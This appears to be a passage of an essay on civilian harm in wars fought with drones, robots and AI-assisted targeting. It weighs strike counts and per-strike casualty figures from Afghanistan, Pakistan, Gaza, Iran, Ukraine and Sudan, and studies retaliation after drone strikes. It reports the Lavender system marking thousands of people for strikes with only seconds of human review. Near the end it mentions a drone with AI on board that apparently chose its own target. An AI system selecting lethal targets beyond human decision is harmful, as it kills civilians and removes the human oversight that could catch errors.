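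| At the barrier (invented figures) | Lives lost if it is a bomb and nobody fires | Chance of a bomb needed to justify firing |
|---|---|---|
| Three soldiers | 3 | 40% |
| Cheap robot, nobody nearby | 0 | 100% |
| Scarce robot whose loss would cost one life later | 1 | 67% |
| Scarce robot whose loss would cost five lives later | 5 | 29% |

A soldier may have an excuse for firing when the chance of an attack is below 40 percent. Holding fire at 35 percent means accepting a one in three chance of death, which is probably more than anyone can ask. That excuse doesn't apply to a cheap robot, which can stay where it is, block the road, shout, and let the car come up to it. If the robot is destroyed, the army can buy another. This is Arkin's argument at its strongest, but it depends on the road being empty, because families queuing at the barrier would count just as three soldiers do.

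In the last two rows, the army has only one such robot. If a bomb destroys it, soldiers will have to guard the barrier until a replacement arrives, and some of them may die. Those lives count, and if there are enough of them, the robot's commander may have a better case for firing than the three soldiers had. But the number of deaths is a guess, and it is easy to guess high. Luban refuses to give soldiers extra weight for the lives they might save later, since the civilian they kill might also have saved lives, for example as a surgeon. A commander who cannot say who will be in danger tonight if the robot is lost cannot cite a "concrete and direct" advantage.

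A robot's price can also create pressure to shoot early, though less visibly. If the robot costs $10 million and nobody would die for lack of it, its price justifies no shooting on Luban's measure. But the officer who loses it will have to explain the loss, and may prefer to have it instructed to fire early. Soldiers at a barrier decide about each car and may hesitate, but a software instruction would apply to every car, so a machine with no fear of death would shoot as early as a frightened soldier. The restraint Arkin describes therefore depends less on the robot's lack of fear than on whether its owners are willing to lose it.

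Simpson and Müller's second condition ought to prevent this, but they are unclear about whether cost counts. They let engineers weigh expense when deciding how strong a bridge must be, but require robots to be as safe for civilians as technology permits. Even if cost counts, the army made its most important decision before the car appeared, when it chose what to put at the barrier. If it could have afforded a cheaper robot there, it cannot justify firing by the price of the one it chose.

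## What happened to civilians in wars fought with remote and AI-directed weapons

The civilian death toll of an air campaign is the number of strikes multiplied by the average number of civilians killed per strike. Defenders of drones usually talk about deaths per strike, which a more accurate weapon should lower. Critics often talk about the number of strikes, which may rise when a weapon is cheaper and safer for the side using it. The toll can therefore rise even while precision improves.

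| Campaign (invented figures) | Strikes | Civilians killed per strike | Civilians killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old weapon | 100 | 0.4 | 40 |
| New weapon, same pace | 100 | 0.2 | 20 |
| New weapon, three times the pace | 300 | 0.2 | 60 |

In the last row, the air force kills half as many civilians per strike as before, but its total toll is 50 percent higher. To keep the toll at 40, it would have had to cut deaths per strike to about 0.13. An air force that strikes ten times as often has to cut deaths per strike by 90 percent to keep its total the same. The calculation leaves out what the extra strikes achieve. If they end a war a year early, they may save more civilians than the 20 added to the toll, though that is not assured.

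American drone strikes outside declared war zones became more frequent under President Obama, and in Pakistan each killed fewer civilians on average. *Double Standards* (Raman, Lushenko and Kreps, 2021) reports that Obama authorised one strike every 5.4 days, ten times President Bush's rate. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British newsroom that tracked the strikes, counted more than three civilians killed per strike in Pakistan under Bush and less than one under Obama, according to *Playing a blinder*, a post on Geographical Imaginations, a blog about the geography of war. With ten times as many strikes, yearly civilian deaths would have stayed level only if "less than one" meant about 0.3. This comparison is rough because the tenfold rise also covers Yemen and Somalia.

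### Drones and jets over Afghanistan

In the best-known per-strike comparison, Larry Lewis found that a drone strike in Afghanistan was ten times as likely as a strike by a crewed aircraft to cause civilian casualties. Lewis studied air operations there for the American military, using classified records from mid-2010 to mid-2011. Commanders had by then tightened the rules on air strikes to protect civilians, and the number of drone strikes was rising fast, according to Geographical Imaginations' *Drones and civilian casualties in Afghanistan* (2013).

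*The Guardian* reported this as drones causing ten times more civilian casualties, which is a different claim. Lewis told Geographical Imaginations that an "engagement" is any use of force against a target, and an "incident" is an engagement that hurts civilians. Drones and crewed aircraft hurt about the same number of civilians per incident, but a much larger share of drone engagements became incidents. Lewis added that drones did not necessarily cause more casualties overall, because the two kinds of aircraft carried out very different numbers of engagements.

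Civilian casualties per strike are therefore also a product of two numbers, the chance that a strike hurts any civilians and the average number it hurts when it does. Suppose jets carry out 2,000 strikes and drones carry out 100. One in 100 jet strikes and one in ten drone strikes hurt civilians, and each of those strikes hurts four people. The jets then hurt 80 civilians and the drones hurt 40. In this example, drones hurt ten times as many civilians per strike as jets but half as many in total.

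The drone crews seem to have aimed more often at the wrong people, or at places where they had failed to notice civilians. Lewis found that about the same number of people were hurt per incident, whereas a larger warhead should have raised that number.

CNA, an American research organisation that analyses military operations, attributes about half of all civilian casualties caused by American forces in Afghanistan to misidentification. In one case troops mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for men with weapons. *Rethinking the Drone War* (Lewis and Vavrichek, 2016) describes two ways troops misidentified civilians. They misread what people were doing, for example by mistaking farmers digging drainage ditches for insurgents burying a bomb, or they treated people as fighters because they were close to fighters.

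Both errors occurred in Uruzgan province in February 2010. The crew of a Predator drone watched two vehicles full of civilians and decided that they were Taliban on their way to attack American special forces nearby. When a third vehicle joined them, the crew decided that it was Taliban too. Commanders could have used helicopters to stop the vehicles and find out who was inside, but before they could do so, two attack helicopters fired on the convoy and killed between 15 and 21 civilians. In a count by type of aircraft, those deaths fall under crewed helicopters, although the mistake began with the drone crew. Drones often find the targets that other aircraft hit, so comparisons of drones and jets are less clear-cut than they look.

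Uruzgan also weakens the argument that drones protect civilians because they can watch for hours. The crew watched the convoy for a long time and gradually formed a mistaken account of it from what they saw. Lewis and Vavrichek conclude that the choice of aircraft matters less than the process around a strike, from training and planning to checking the results and learning from them. Lewis does not expect the tenfold figure to recur elsewhere, but he expects the same causes to persist unless someone addresses them.

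### Stricter rules in Pakistan

Raman and colleagues provide the best evidence that drones can spare civilians, from a study of a change in the rules for American strikes in Pakistan. Under Bush, officials needed "reasonable certainty" before a strike, which allowed for some civilian deaths. Under Obama, the standard became "near certainty" that they had the right person and that no civilian would die. Officials also had to judge that the target was a continuing and imminent threat to Americans and that nobody could capture him.

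Obama announced the new standard in May 2013, but officials told Raman and colleagues that they had applied it about two years earlier. The researchers therefore looked for a sudden drop in civilian deaths at the earlier date. They used regression discontinuity, which treats strikes just before and just after a cutoff as comparable and attributes any jump at the cutoff to the new rule. Civilian deaths fell by 12 a month, or two casualties per strike, and the researchers estimated that the policy spared 320 civilians. They valued this gain at $80 million to $260 million, or $250,000 to about $810,000 a person. American regulators usually value an American life at around $10 million.

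The raid on Osama bin Laden's compound in May 2011 came close to the cutoff and did lasting damage to American relations with Pakistan. If that changed where or how often the United States struck, the estimated effect of the new rule would include the effect of that change. The estimated drop of two casualties per strike is also puzzlingly large, because the Bureau's average for Obama's presidency up to 2014 was less than one civilian killed per strike. Either the rate just before the cutoff must have been unusually high, or "casualties" must include many injured people.

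The direction of the change is easier to believe. The Bureau confirmed no civilian deaths from drones in Pakistan in 2013 or 2014. CNA's *Drone Strikes in Pakistan* found that, before the rules had fully changed, the strikes the Central Intelligence Agency directed in Pakistan were more likely to hurt civilians than the American military's drone strikes in Afghanistan. The aircraft were much the same in both places, so the difference must come from who was using them, under what rules and against whom.

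Comparisons across different wars need more caution. Zenko's *U.S. Airstrikes in Iraq and Syria, Versus Drone Strikes in Pakistan* used only U.S. government figures. By the government's count, 473 strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia, nearly all by drones, had killed about 90 civilians by the end of 2015, or 0.19 per strike. In Iraq and Syria, 12,354 air strikes, almost all by crewed aircraft, had killed 119 civilians, or about 0.01 per strike. The first rate is about twenty times the second, but the government counted strikes differently in the two places. In Iraq and Syria, one "strike" could include many attacks in the same area, and a single strike in November 2015 destroyed 283 oil trucks.

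Zenko does not believe the low figure for Iraq and Syria either. If the real number of civilian deaths there was about 2,350, the gap between drones and manned aircraft disappears. In *Are Drones More Precise Than Manned Aircraft?*, Zenko and Wolf had tried to allow for an undercount by averaging the Pentagon's count with that of Airwars, a group that collects local reports of civilian deaths. They also included air strikes in Afghanistan, and found drone strikes about 30 times as likely to kill a civilian as strikes by manned aircraft. Much of the gap may reflect a difference in targets. The air war against the Islamic State group often hit trucks, buildings and fighting positions, while the drone strikes were mostly aimed at individuals who lived among civilians.

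Official counts also tend to understate civilian deaths, because an air force that mistakes civilians for fighters will usually record them as dead fighters. In July 2008 American aircraft hit a group of Afghans in Deh Bala district who were walking to a wedding. A military spokesman denied that any civilians had died until local people found and identified the bodies. In Pakistan the United States reportedly counted every man of military age in a strike zone as a combatant unless intelligence later cleared him. Lewis and Vavrichek point out that international law requires the opposite assumption.

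### Targeting in Gaza

Rules and training explain most of what researchers know about deaths per strike. Software most clearly affects the number of strikes, because an air force can attack only the targets it finds. Aviv Kochavi, who led the Israeli military until January 2023, said in a 2023 interview that intelligence staff had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza and that a new system produced 100 in a day.

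After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, Israeli forces used that capacity. *The Guardian* reported in December 2023 that they had struck 15,000 targets in Gaza in the first 35 days, compared with between 5,000 and 6,000 in the 51-day war of 2014. By 10 November 2023, the 35th day, Gaza's health ministry had counted about 11,100 dead. A United Nations inquiry counted 2,251 Palestinian dead in the 2014 war, of whom 1,462 were civilians.

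| Gaza | Targets struck per day | Palestinians killed per target | Palestinians killed per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 (51 days) | about 110 | about 0.4 | about 44 |
| 2023 (first 35 days) | about 430 | about 0.7 | about 320 |

The daily death toll was about seven times as high in 2023. The pace of strikes had roughly quadrupled, and deaths per target had nearly doubled. These figures are rough, because both death counts include fighters and people killed by artillery and in ground combat. But they don't fit the hope that better targeting would make each strike safer for people nearby, and the faster pace seems to have raised the toll more than the increase in deaths per target did.

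In April 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* that six Israeli intelligence officers had told him about Lavender, a system that estimated how likely each man in Gaza was to belong to an armed group. In the first weeks of the war, it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds checking each target, mostly to make sure it was male. At that speed, one person could check the whole list in 26 working days. The officers understood that Lavender was wrong in about 10 percent of cases, which would mean up to 3,700 people were wrongly marked.

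The Israeli military denied that it used a system to identify militants in this way. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence sources and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. Outsiders cannot verify either account. Abraham had six sources, but they were anonymous, and the military has not published the records that would show which account is correct.

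According to two of the officers in his report, the army allowed strikes to kill 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant and more than 100 for some senior militant commanders. AI supplied the names, but army commanders set these limits, so even a flawless list of militants would not have protected the families who lived with them.

### Targeting in the Iran war

In the war against Iran, American forces hit at least 1,000 targets on the first day, an average of at least one every 86 seconds, and 13,000 in the first month, more than 400 a day. This is close to the Israeli pace in Gaza in 2023, though the strikes were spread over a far larger country. Jungherr and colleagues note that reports of civilian casualties there sharpened concern about AI target selection.

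A fast pace of strikes does not prove that nobody checked the targets. Armies prepare their opening strikes long in advance, so analysts may have had months to examine the first day's targets. Software that finds new targets should matter most later in a campaign, when the prepared list runs out. Even then, checking 1,000 targets a day for an hour each would take 125 people working eight-hour shifts, and the Pentagon could easily supply them. Feldstein's remark that operators have very little time for review suggests that it did not, though he was speaking as an outside expert.

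Research on automation gives reason to worry even when a person approves every strike. According to Jungherr and colleagues' summary of the findings, people who supervise a machine that is usually right tend to lose track of the situation and struggle to step in when it is wrong. Under time pressure, their approval can become a formality.

The most notorious harm of the campaign is the strike on the girls' school in Minab on the first day. The school could have ended up on a target list because of an old map, a hurried analyst or a ranking by software, and the pace of the bombing cannot show which. Pace matters in each case, because it reduces the chance that someone will notice the error. Iran was also one of six places whose wars McAvoy, Rogers and Gillard (2026), in *Speed, Scale and Disregard*, examined for the Norwegian Refugee Council, an aid organisation. In all six, including Iran,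 they found very large-scale damage to the infrastructure that civilians live on. When power fails, so do water treatment, hospitals and banking. (Iran's own strikes on neighbouring states added other victims.)

CNA's work on Afghanistan suggests that having a person decide whether to fire is a weak safeguard, because human judgement at that moment is often poor. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American or allied fire caused 17 percent of American casualties. From 2009, forces in Afghanistan did better by moving some of the checking earlier, using surveillance to learn what normal civilian life in a place looked like before anyone had to decide whether to shoot. CNA found that this reduced civilian casualties with no apparent harm to the missions. Software could help with that preparation if armies used the hours it saves for checking instead of for more targets.

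### Small drones in Ukraine

In the war in Ukraine, drone pilots on both sides see the people they kill on live video. They steer short-range drones, which are small, cheap aircraft, into their targets or use them to drop grenades. United Nations monitors count civilians killed and injured by these drones separately from the victims of long-range drones and missiles.

| Period | Killed by short-range drones | Injured by short-range drones |
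|---|---|---|
| February 2022 to April 2025 | 395 | 2,635 |
| January to June 2025 | 218 | 1,511 |
| January to June 2026 | 418 | 2,437 |
| October 2026 | 68 | 380 |

In Ukraine, short-range drones killed more civilians in the first six months of 2026 (Reuters, *UN reports jump in Ukraine civilian toll driven by drone attacks*, 2026) than in the first 38 months of the full-scale invasion (UN News, *Short-range drone attacks deepen crisis on Ukrainian frontlines*, 2025). June was the worst month up to then, according to the United Nations in Ukraine (2026). UN monitors count victims, not launches, so it is unclear from their figures how much of the rise comes from more drones and how much from more harm per drone. The increase in drones probably explains most of the rise, because their number has grown so much.

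*Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026), by the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine, records at least 372 civilian deaths in October 2026. Long-range missiles and drones killed 177 people, glide bombs 92 and short-range drones 68. Short-range drones were not behind the autumn increase, since their October toll was slightly below their monthly average for the first half of the year. A glide bomb has wings that carry it to its target, so a Russian pilot can release it from beyond the reach of most Ukrainian air defences. This is close to the crewed high-altitude bombing Shaw described. From January to October, 2,957 civilians were killed and 17,218 injured, 63 percent more casualties than in the same months of 2025.

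A temporary local ceasefire near Oleshky, in the Kherson region, served as a small natural experiment in October. Strikes almost stopped, and the monitors recorded no civilian casualties from attacks anywhere in the region during the ceasefire, though mines continued to hurt people.

Russia and Ukraine both use drones, so neither side is safe from them. Through April 2025, 89 percent of civilian casualties from short-range drones occurred in territory that Ukraine controlled and 11 percent in occupied territory. Russian authorities said that at least 90 civilians died in occupied territory in October 2026 and at least 59 in Russia. UN monitors had confirmed only 12 deaths in occupied territory and could not verify most of the reported cases because they have no access. The true share of casualties on the Russian side may therefore be higher than the UN's figures suggest, though it is probably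 still smaller than the share on the Ukrainian side.

### Drones in Sudan

Sudan's army and the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group, have been fighting each other since April 2023. Between January and October 2026, the UN Human Rights Office confirmed the deaths of more than 2,230 civilians in that war, more than 1,630 of them killed by drones, according to a UN press release carried in allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026). The real numbers are likely to be higher. Drones caused over 80 percent of the deaths in the first half of the year and about 62 percent in the following four months. Drone strikes by both sides killed at least 306 people in the first three weeks of October, according to an earlier allAfrica report.

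By the UN office's minimum count for the first half of the year, drones struck markets 39 times and health facilities 16 times. They also hit civilian vehicles 20 times and fuel depots or tankers 17 times. Some sites were hit more than once. Between 20 October and 4 November, 29 strikes that the UN attributes to the Rapid Support Forces hit power and fuel facilities in 11 states. The blackouts interrupted dialysis and surgery, and cut off clean water for people far from the fighting. Any resulting deaths would be indirect casualties in Shaw's terms, and few of them will appear in a count of people killed by drones.

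In Sudan, drone attacks rose by 81 percent in 2025 and deaths from them by 600 percent, according to a summary box in NDTV's *Over 1,000 Civilians Died In Sudan Drone Strikes In First 5 Months* (2026). The box is a weak source, written by software and reviewed by journalists. Its figures would mean seven times as many deaths from 1.8 times as many attacks, or nearly four times as many deaths per attack as the year before. If this is even roughly right, Sudan is the opposite of the hopeful case in which more strikes come with fewer deaths per strike.

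### Three causes in one total

McAvoy and colleagues say that armed forces are carrying out more strikes, faster and against a wider range of targets, while checking them less carefully. More than 100 states and dozens of armed groups now have drones, which have become the largest cause of civilian deaths in several wars. AI produces targets faster than people can check them. In the foreword, Jan Egeland, who heads the Norwegian Refugee Council, mentions reports of at least one case in which a drone with AI on board apparently chose its own target.

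Explanations for the harm vary. Some armies intend to obey the law but have blind spots in their planning. Others stretch the definition of a military target to cover anything that helps sustain a war, drop large bombs on towns, or strike the same place twice and kill the rescuers. In many cases, civilians are the target. A total such as Sudan's 1,630 combines all of these causes, and only some of them relate to keeping soldiers safe.

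The causes of civilian harm can be sorted into three groups by asking what would have spared the civilians and whether it would have put the attackers in more danger.

| Cause | What would have spared the civilians | More danger for the attackers? |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate attack on civilians | Not attacking them | No |
| Weak checking of targets | More time, better information, stricter rules | Usually not |
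| Risk transfer | A way of fighting that exposes the attackers more | Yes |

Deliberate attacks on civilians are easiest to see in Ukraine. Greenwood, who keeps a public database of such attacks around the world, has seen a steep rise since early 2024 in the use of small drones to hunt unarmed people (*What Can We Do About Drone Attacks on Civilians?*, 2026). One video from August 2026 shows an attack on a man selling vegetables at a market in Kherson. Another, filmed by the drone, shows it chasing a man at a market in the city. Greenwood thinks the practice has spread partly because fighters on both sides post their videos, software and advice online, where anyone can copy them.

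Uncrewed weapons created a new danger in many of these attacks, rather than shifting to civilians a danger that soldiers would otherwise have faced. Russian troops are across the Dnipro river from Kherson. Without a drone, a soldier who wanted to kill shoppers there would have had to cross the river or shell the market without seeing whom he hit. The drone lets him pick out and follow one person. The strikes on power stations in Sudan, some of them hundreds of kilometres from any front, were also a new danger.

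Attackers checked targets poorly in Uruzgan, probably in Minab, and in much of what Abraham's sources described. An analyst in an office is in no more danger after 20 minutes with a file than after 20 seconds. Checking quickly saved time and produced more targets. It could count as risk transfer only if delay would have endangered troops on the ground, for instance if the man in the file was about to fire a rocket at them. Abraham's sources said the army preferred to bomb junior militants at home because they were easier to find there, which does not suggest an emergency. The legal duty to do everything feasible to verify a target is strongest in cases like these, where attackers can check at almost no risk to themselves.

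Risk transfer in the strict sense is rarer, or at least harder to spot. The clearest example in Lewis and Vavrichek's book involves soldiers on the ground. On 4 May 2009 the Taliban ambushed Afghan troops and a few American advisers in Farah province. American Marines came to help and called in air strikes, first on the attackers and then on compounds in a village behind them. The Marines inspected the damage from the nearby strikes but stayed out of the village because it was too dangerous. American officials first denied that the strikes had hurt civilians, and the head of the Marine Corps suggested that the Taliban had killed the families with grenades. Within two weeks, an investigation found that the air strikes had caused dozens of civilian casualties.

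The Marines' caution was reasonable, and they had few supplies for a longer stay. But it still put civilians at risk, because an army that doesn't inspect what it has hit cannot learn why it went wrong. American forces in Afghanistan later sent people to strike sites more often, and these visits were far less likely than aerial cameras to miss civilian harm. An army that relies on aircraft alone gives up these visits to protect its soldiers, which leaves civilians in more danger from the next strike. Ground robots could plausibly help, since they can look inside a ruined house without putting a Marine in the village.

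The Farah bombing also suggests that taking soldiers out of danger could spare civilians. The Marines called for bombs because Afghan troops and American advisers were under fire. If nobody on their side had been in danger, they would have had less reason to bomb the compounds.

### The comparison nobody has made

To measure risk transfer, a researcher would need to compare operations that differ only in how much danger the attackers accept, with similar targets, the same information and the same rules about civilian harm. The extra civilians killed by the method that is safer for the attackers are the risk it transferred. Dividing their number by the number of soldiers it saved gives Luban's ratio.

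Lewis's data on Afghanistan cover one war and one year, but they can't show much about risk transfer. The Taliban could rarely hit a fast jet, so its crew was almost as safe as a drone crew in Nevada, and sending a drone instead removed very little danger that could be transferred to civilians. The tenfold gap in civilian harm must therefore have some other cause, most likely weaker checking or harder targets for the drones. Raman and colleagues studied a change in the rules while the weapon stayed the same, so their estimate also measures checking. They add that protecting civilians better often means more risk for one's own forces, which officials may be unwilling to accept. If so, there is some transfer at the margin, but their data can't show how much.

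It would be useful to compare drone strikes with raids by soldiers on the same kind of target. American forces in Afghanistan carried out many of both, and military records like those Lewis used could show who died in each. Comparing only the averages would mislead, because commanders sent soldiers when they wanted prisoners or documents, and drones when the target was remote or well guarded. A better approach would be to study nights when commanders had already picked a target but bad weather or a breakdown grounded the drones. If they sent soldiers instead, the civilian toll of those raids could be compared with that of similar strikes. Cancelled operations would be just as valuable, since they would show how many strikes happen only because a drone is available.

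The records from Ukraine and Sudan support far fewer conclusions. The UN counts victims by weapon, but its totals do not show how many drones the armies launched, what the armies were aiming at or what they would have done without drones. Both sides also use drones, which makes the effects harder to judge. When the enemy hunts drone crews, drone use as a whole may put a side's soldiers in more danger even though each of its drones spares a soldier, so comparing a protected side with an exposed one makes little sense.

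Sorting the strikes by target would still help. When a drone hits a house near a trench, the relevant comparison is whether infantry would have killed fewer civilians clearing the house but lost more of their own soldiers. That comparison hardly applies to most of the 39 strikes on Sudanese markets because, unless fighters were using the market, the attackers could have spared the shoppers at no risk to themselves by not striking it.

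## Retaliation against civilians and third countries

An army that fights with machines gives its enemy fewer soldiers to shoot at. An opponent who cannot reach the attacker's soldiers has four options:

1. *Give in.* Serbia did this in June 1999, after 78 days of NATO bombing.
2. *Destroy the machines.* Shooting drones down, jamming them or blowing them up on the ground costs the attacker money but few lives.
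3. *Hit softer targets in the attacker's homeland.* In May 2010 Faisal Shahzad left a car bomb in Times Square in New York, which failed to explode. He said he was answering American drone strikes in Pakistan.
4. *Hit whatever is within reach.* This can mean the attacker's foreign bases, its allies, merchant ships or neighbouring countries.

An opponent can combine these, or hide for a while. In 2010 Osama bin Laden advised his followers to move to the Afghan province of Kunar, where mountains and trees would protect them from aircraft.

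Kahn's prediction that riskless war pushes the weaker side towards attacking civilians holds only if the attacker's soldiers are out of reach, civilians are within reach, and the weaker side expects to gain by killing civilians. The last condition is far from certain. Kalyvas (2004) argues in *The Paradox of Terrorism in Civil War* that indiscriminate violence against civilians is counterproductive under conditions common in civil wars.

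The prediction also assumes that the opponent would have spared the civilians if soldiers had been easier to hit, because retaliation is risk transfer only if the soldiers' safety helped to cause it. The Taliban killed thousands of Afghan civilians while American patrols were driving past their villages, so those deaths are hard to attribute to the safety of drone pilots.

### Violence after drone strikes in Pakistan

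The American drone campaign in Pakistan's tribal areas is the most studied case. Comparing militant attacks before and after each strike would mislead, because the United States may strike most where militants are already most active. Researchers have therefore looked for strikes whose timing or success depended partly on luck.

In *The Impact of US Drone Strikes on Terrorism in Pakistan*, Johnston and Sarbahi (2016) tracked the seven districts of the tribal areas week by week from January 2007 to September 2011, controlling for each district's usual level of violence and for events that affected all the districts in the same week. They argue that the week of a strike was close to random, since clouds, a shortage of drones or an official's work schedule could delay it. In weeks with strikes, militants carried out fewer attacks on civilians, killed fewer people and murdered fewer tribal elders,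 whom they often suspected of helping the government. Violence also fell slightly in surrounding areas, so the militants had not simply moved there. Johnston and Sarbahi found no sign that the effect lasted beyond the week.

Mir and Moore (2019), in *Drones, Surveillance, and Violence*, compared places where American drones were allowed to fly with places where they were not, and estimated that the programme prevented roughly 9 to 13 attacks a month. They attribute much of this to militants' fear of being targeted, which restricted their movement and communication and made them distrust each other.

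Rigterink (2020), in *The Wane of Command*, compared strikes that killed a militant leader with strikes that aimed at one and missed. Of 45 strikes on people whom an independent database recognised as leaders, 15 hit and 30 missed. After a miss, the leader's group continued much as before, with about seven attacks a month worldwide. After a hit, it carried out 48 to 70 percent more attacks in three of the next six months, or roughly three to five extra attacks in each of those months. The effect disappeared after about seven months. The sample of 15 hits is small, and the result is sensitive to which al-Qaeda branches count as part of al-Qaeda.

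The largest estimate of harm comes from *Gone with the wind* (Mahmood and Jetter, 2023). Drones fly less in strong winds, so Mahmood and Jetter used daily wind conditions to isolate the effect of 420 strikes between 2006 and 2016. They concluded that the strikes caused up to 19 percent of all terrorist attacks in Pakistan in that period, and more than 3,000 deaths. That would be about seven later deaths per strike, far more than the number of civilians killed in the average strike.

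| Study | Comparison | Where attacks were counted | Time after a strike | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johnston and Sarbahi | Weeks with and without strikes | Tribal areas and up to 150 km around | Same week | Fewer, less deadly attacks |
| Mir and Moore | Places open and closed to drones | Tribal areas | Months | 9 to 13 fewer attacks a month |
| Rigterink | Leaders hit and leaders missed | Worldwide, by the leader's group | Six months | 48 to 70 percent more in three months |
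| Mahmood and Jetter | Windier and calmer days | All of Pakistan | Days and weeks | Strikes caused up to 19 percent of attacks |

These results conflict less than they seem to. Drone strikes could reduce militant violence in the tribal areas for a week and still provoke bombings in Karachi a month later. Rigterink's result is also compatible with a drone programme that reduces violence overall, because she compared strikes that killed a leader with strikes that missed him, rather than having a programme with having none.

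But the methods are not equally reliable. Johnston and Sarbahi have to assume that nothing else in a district changed in the week of a strike. The wind method avoids the problem that violence attracts strikes, because, as Mahbub ul Haq Research Centre's *Killing to Multiply?* explains, neither drones nor terrorists can affect the weather. However, it requires that wind affect terrorism only through drones, and strong wind might also ground Pakistani helicopters or delay a militant's journey. Haddad, Hennicke and colleagues (2023), in *Comment on "Gone with the Wind"*, reproduced every table and figure, which rules out errors of calculation but can't show whether that assumption holds. The short local lull is the most reliable of the four findings, and the toll of 3,000 is best read as an upper estimate.

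None of this confirms Kahn's prediction. Rigterink thinks the extra attacks happened mainly because new leaders could not control their men. The attacks that leaders tend to dislike, on civilians and without any public claim of responsibility, rose the most. If she is right, killing the same leader in a commando raid would have had much the same effect, and the drone pilot's safety was irrelevant. Mahmood and Jetter found something closer to evidence of retaliation, with more anger in newspaper coverage of drones and more protests against the United States. They also found more positive emotion, so the strikes divided opinion. A raid or a bombing by crewed aircraft might have caused as much anger, but there are no confirmed American air strikes by crewed aircraft in Pakistan for comparison.

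### Iran's strikes on its neighbours

Iran began firing at the countries around it on 28 February 2026, the day the United States and Israel attacked it. In the first 41 days it launched about 6,400 missiles and drones at seven Arab states. The United Arab Emirates took the most, with 342 missiles and 1,699 drones by 18 March. Many of the drones were Shaheds, which fly to a target and explode.

On the first day, a Shahed exploded outside a luxury hotel in Dubai and injured four people, and a drone killed a Nepali security guard at Abu Dhabi's airport, according to Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026). Later strikes hit blocks of flats, embassies, ports, energy plants and Dubai's financial district. By 16 March the Gulf governments had counted at least 11 civilians killed and 268 injured, most of them migrant workers. The death toll had reached about 28 by June, according to Amnesty International's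 *Deadly drone strikes on Bahrain and Saudi Arabia may constitute war crimes* (2026). According to official figures, American and Israeli air strikes had killed at least 2,362 civilians inside Iran.

The toll of 28 deaths from thousands of weapons is small largely because of air defences. The Emirates said they stopped more than 90 percent of attacks. The true toll may be higher, because Gulf governments restricted information and arrested more than 1,000 people in a crackdown that covered posts about the attacks. Even at the reported toll, the strikes had killed about twice as many Gulf civilians by mid-May as the war had killed American service members.

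Amnesty investigated two strikes closely. On 2 March two munitions, probably Shaheds, hit an oil tanker under repair in a Bahraini dry dock and killed a Bangladeshi worker, SM Tareq. Six days later another probable Shahed hit a workers' camp at Al Kharj in Saudi Arabia and killed three men who worked for a cleaning company. The likely target was Prince Sultan Air Base, about 15 kilometres away, which American forces use.

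Iran also closed the Strait of Hormuz, which before the war carried around a fifth of the oil the world used. Its attacks on Gulf energy sites helped push up oil prices, The Algemeiner's *Iranian Strikes Pose 'Existential Threat,' Gulf States Tell UN* (2026) reported in March. Prices fell in June when the two sides announced a preliminary deal to end the war and reopen the strait (Hafezi, Ehab and Pamuk, *Iran, US agree to halt war and reopen Hormuz*, 2026). But on 3 December Iran said that another tanker had hit a mine in the strait, and by then an American blockade of Iranian shipping had redirected 163 commercial vessels, according to CBS News' *Iran claims more tankers hitting sea mines in Strait of Hormuz*.

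Truces did not protect neighbouring countries for long either. Arab News' *Has the US-Iran war's real cost been obscured by economic fallout?* (2026) reports that on 28 June, during a ceasefire, Kuwait's defences stopped two ballistic missiles, and a drone struck a residential building in Bahrain. In July, Iran struck Bahrain, Kuwait and Jordan in response to new American attacks, according to Gulf Daily News. In September, it struck Jordan, Kuwait, Iraq and Bahrain, according to Amnesty International (2026).

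### Why Iran chose these targets

Iran, under attack mostly from the air, hit cleaners, dockworkers and hotel guests in other countries. This resembles what Kahn predicted, but Iran could also reach American forces. An Iranian drone killed six American soldiers in Kuwait, and Iran attacked Prince Sultan Air Base regularly until April. If Iran had turned to civilians because it could not hit soldiers, its strikes on hotels and airports should have begun after its attacks on the bases had failed, but they began on the first day.

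The safety of American forces cannot explain why Iran attacked hotels, airports and ports in the Gulf in 2026, because those forces were at least as safe in two earlier episodes when Iran attacked no such targets. In January 2020 an American drone killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani in Baghdad without endangering a pilot, and Iran responded with missiles at two bases in Iraq that housed American troops. In June 2025 American bombers struck Iranian nuclear sites and returned unharmed, and Iran responded with missiles at an air base in Qatar used by American forces. The stakes were higher in 2026 because the attack of 28 February killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and his successors had good reason to think the regime might fall.

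Proximity and coercion explain most of where the strikes fell. Gulf cities are a few hundred kilometres from Iran, while a Shahed launched from Iran cannot reach the United States. A general in Iran's Revolutionary Guards also said that Iran "will hit all economic centers in the region", which makes sense as a way to get Gulf rulers to plead with Washington. Iraq tried something similar in 1991. Although it had half a million American soldiers within reach, it fired about 40 missiles at Israel, which had stayed out of the war, hoping to draw Israel in and split the coalition.

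The coercion had mixed results. Gulf states had not asked for the war, but after two weeks of attacks they urged Washington to keep fighting until it had seriously weakened Iran's forces, the kind of backfire Kalyvas describes. By late June, according to The Irish Times' *More trouble in the Strait* (2026), they had lost faith in America's security guarantee, which gave Iran an advantage.

Low exposure may still have mattered a little. Had the United States massed an invasion army in Kuwait, Iran would have had better military targets and might have spent fewer drones on cities. Iran defended its strikes by saying that it was aiming at places where American personnel had moved from nearby bases. Moving soldiers from a base to a hotel is a plainer form of risk transfer, because it makes them safer and endangers the other guests. Human Rights Watch could not confirm Iran's claim for the buildings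 it examined. But the State Department said that a strike on a hotel in Bahrain had injured two Defense Department employees, and local people said that American military personnel often stayed there.

### Stray drones and falling debris

Drones can also endanger countries that nobody means to attack. On 10 March 2022, two weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, a Soviet-made reconnaissance drone flew across Romania and Hungary and crashed near a student residence in Zagreb, Croatia. Nobody was hurt. A lost pilot can turn round or ask for help, but a drone with faulty or jammed navigation may fly on until its fuel runs out. Jamming that protects people under a drone's intended path can therefore send it towards others.

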